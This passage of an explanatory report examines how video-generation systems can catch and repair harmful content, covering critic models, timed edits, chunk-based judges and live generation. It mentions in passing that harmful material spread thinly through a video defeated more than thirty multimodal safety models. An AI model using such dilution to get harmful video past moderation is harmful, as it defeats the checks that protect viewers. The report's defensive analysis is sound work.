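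Longer clips are also less likely to be acceptable. Suppose each second has a 5% chance of showing an open wound, independently of the others. Then 60% of ten-second clips contain no wound, and a service with a perfect critic would need 1.7 drafts on average to get one, at a cost of about $1.20. Only 21% of thirty-second clips would pass, so the service would need 4.7 drafts on average, at a cost of nearly $10. Wounds usually stay on screen for more than a second, so the real increase in drafts and cost would be smaller.

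Editing a video can fix a flaw without discarding the good parts. Omni can change part of a clip and keep the rest, according to Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, and Seedance 2.5 accepts edits at specific times. A critic could report that the soldier on the left has an open wound from 4.0 to 4.5 seconds, and the editor could repair only those frames. But Google DeepMind lists consistency throughout edits as a remaining weakness of Omni. The critic would have to inspect the whole edited clip again, since a wound removed from one frame may return in another.

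Rules about events are harder to apply. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the video-language model received one chunk at a time, usually about three quarters of a second long. That is long enough to find a wound, but an execution may take several seconds. This may partly explain why their defence did worst on harmful sequences of actions, letting through 3.89 harmful frames on average, compared with 0.32 for pornography that began at once. They also cite earlier work in which harmful content spread thinly through a video defeated more than thirty multimodal models.

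Giving the critic longer stretches of video would help it follow events but would take more computation. *SafeLens* (2026) notes that strong video judges such as SafeWatch-8B are relatively slow and use the same amount of computation on every clip. Its approach combines fast screening with slower analysis.

A correct criticism of an event may not make the repair obvious. *CleanVideo* (2026), another erasure method, covers only visual concepts that have a reliable safe substitute or that the generator can leave out. An intact uniform can replace an open wound. But if the prisoner in the battlefield clip is no longer shot, the editor has to decide what happens instead, and every later frame has to be consistent with that choice.

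Live video leaves even less room for revision. Self-Forcing keeps a record of the chunks it has generated, and a harmful chunk in that record makes later chunks more likely to repeat the same content, so changing the prompt partway does not remove the harm. A revision loop would have to withhold the harmful chunk, restore the record to its state before that chunk and generate again while the viewer waited. It could not change frames the viewer had already watched.
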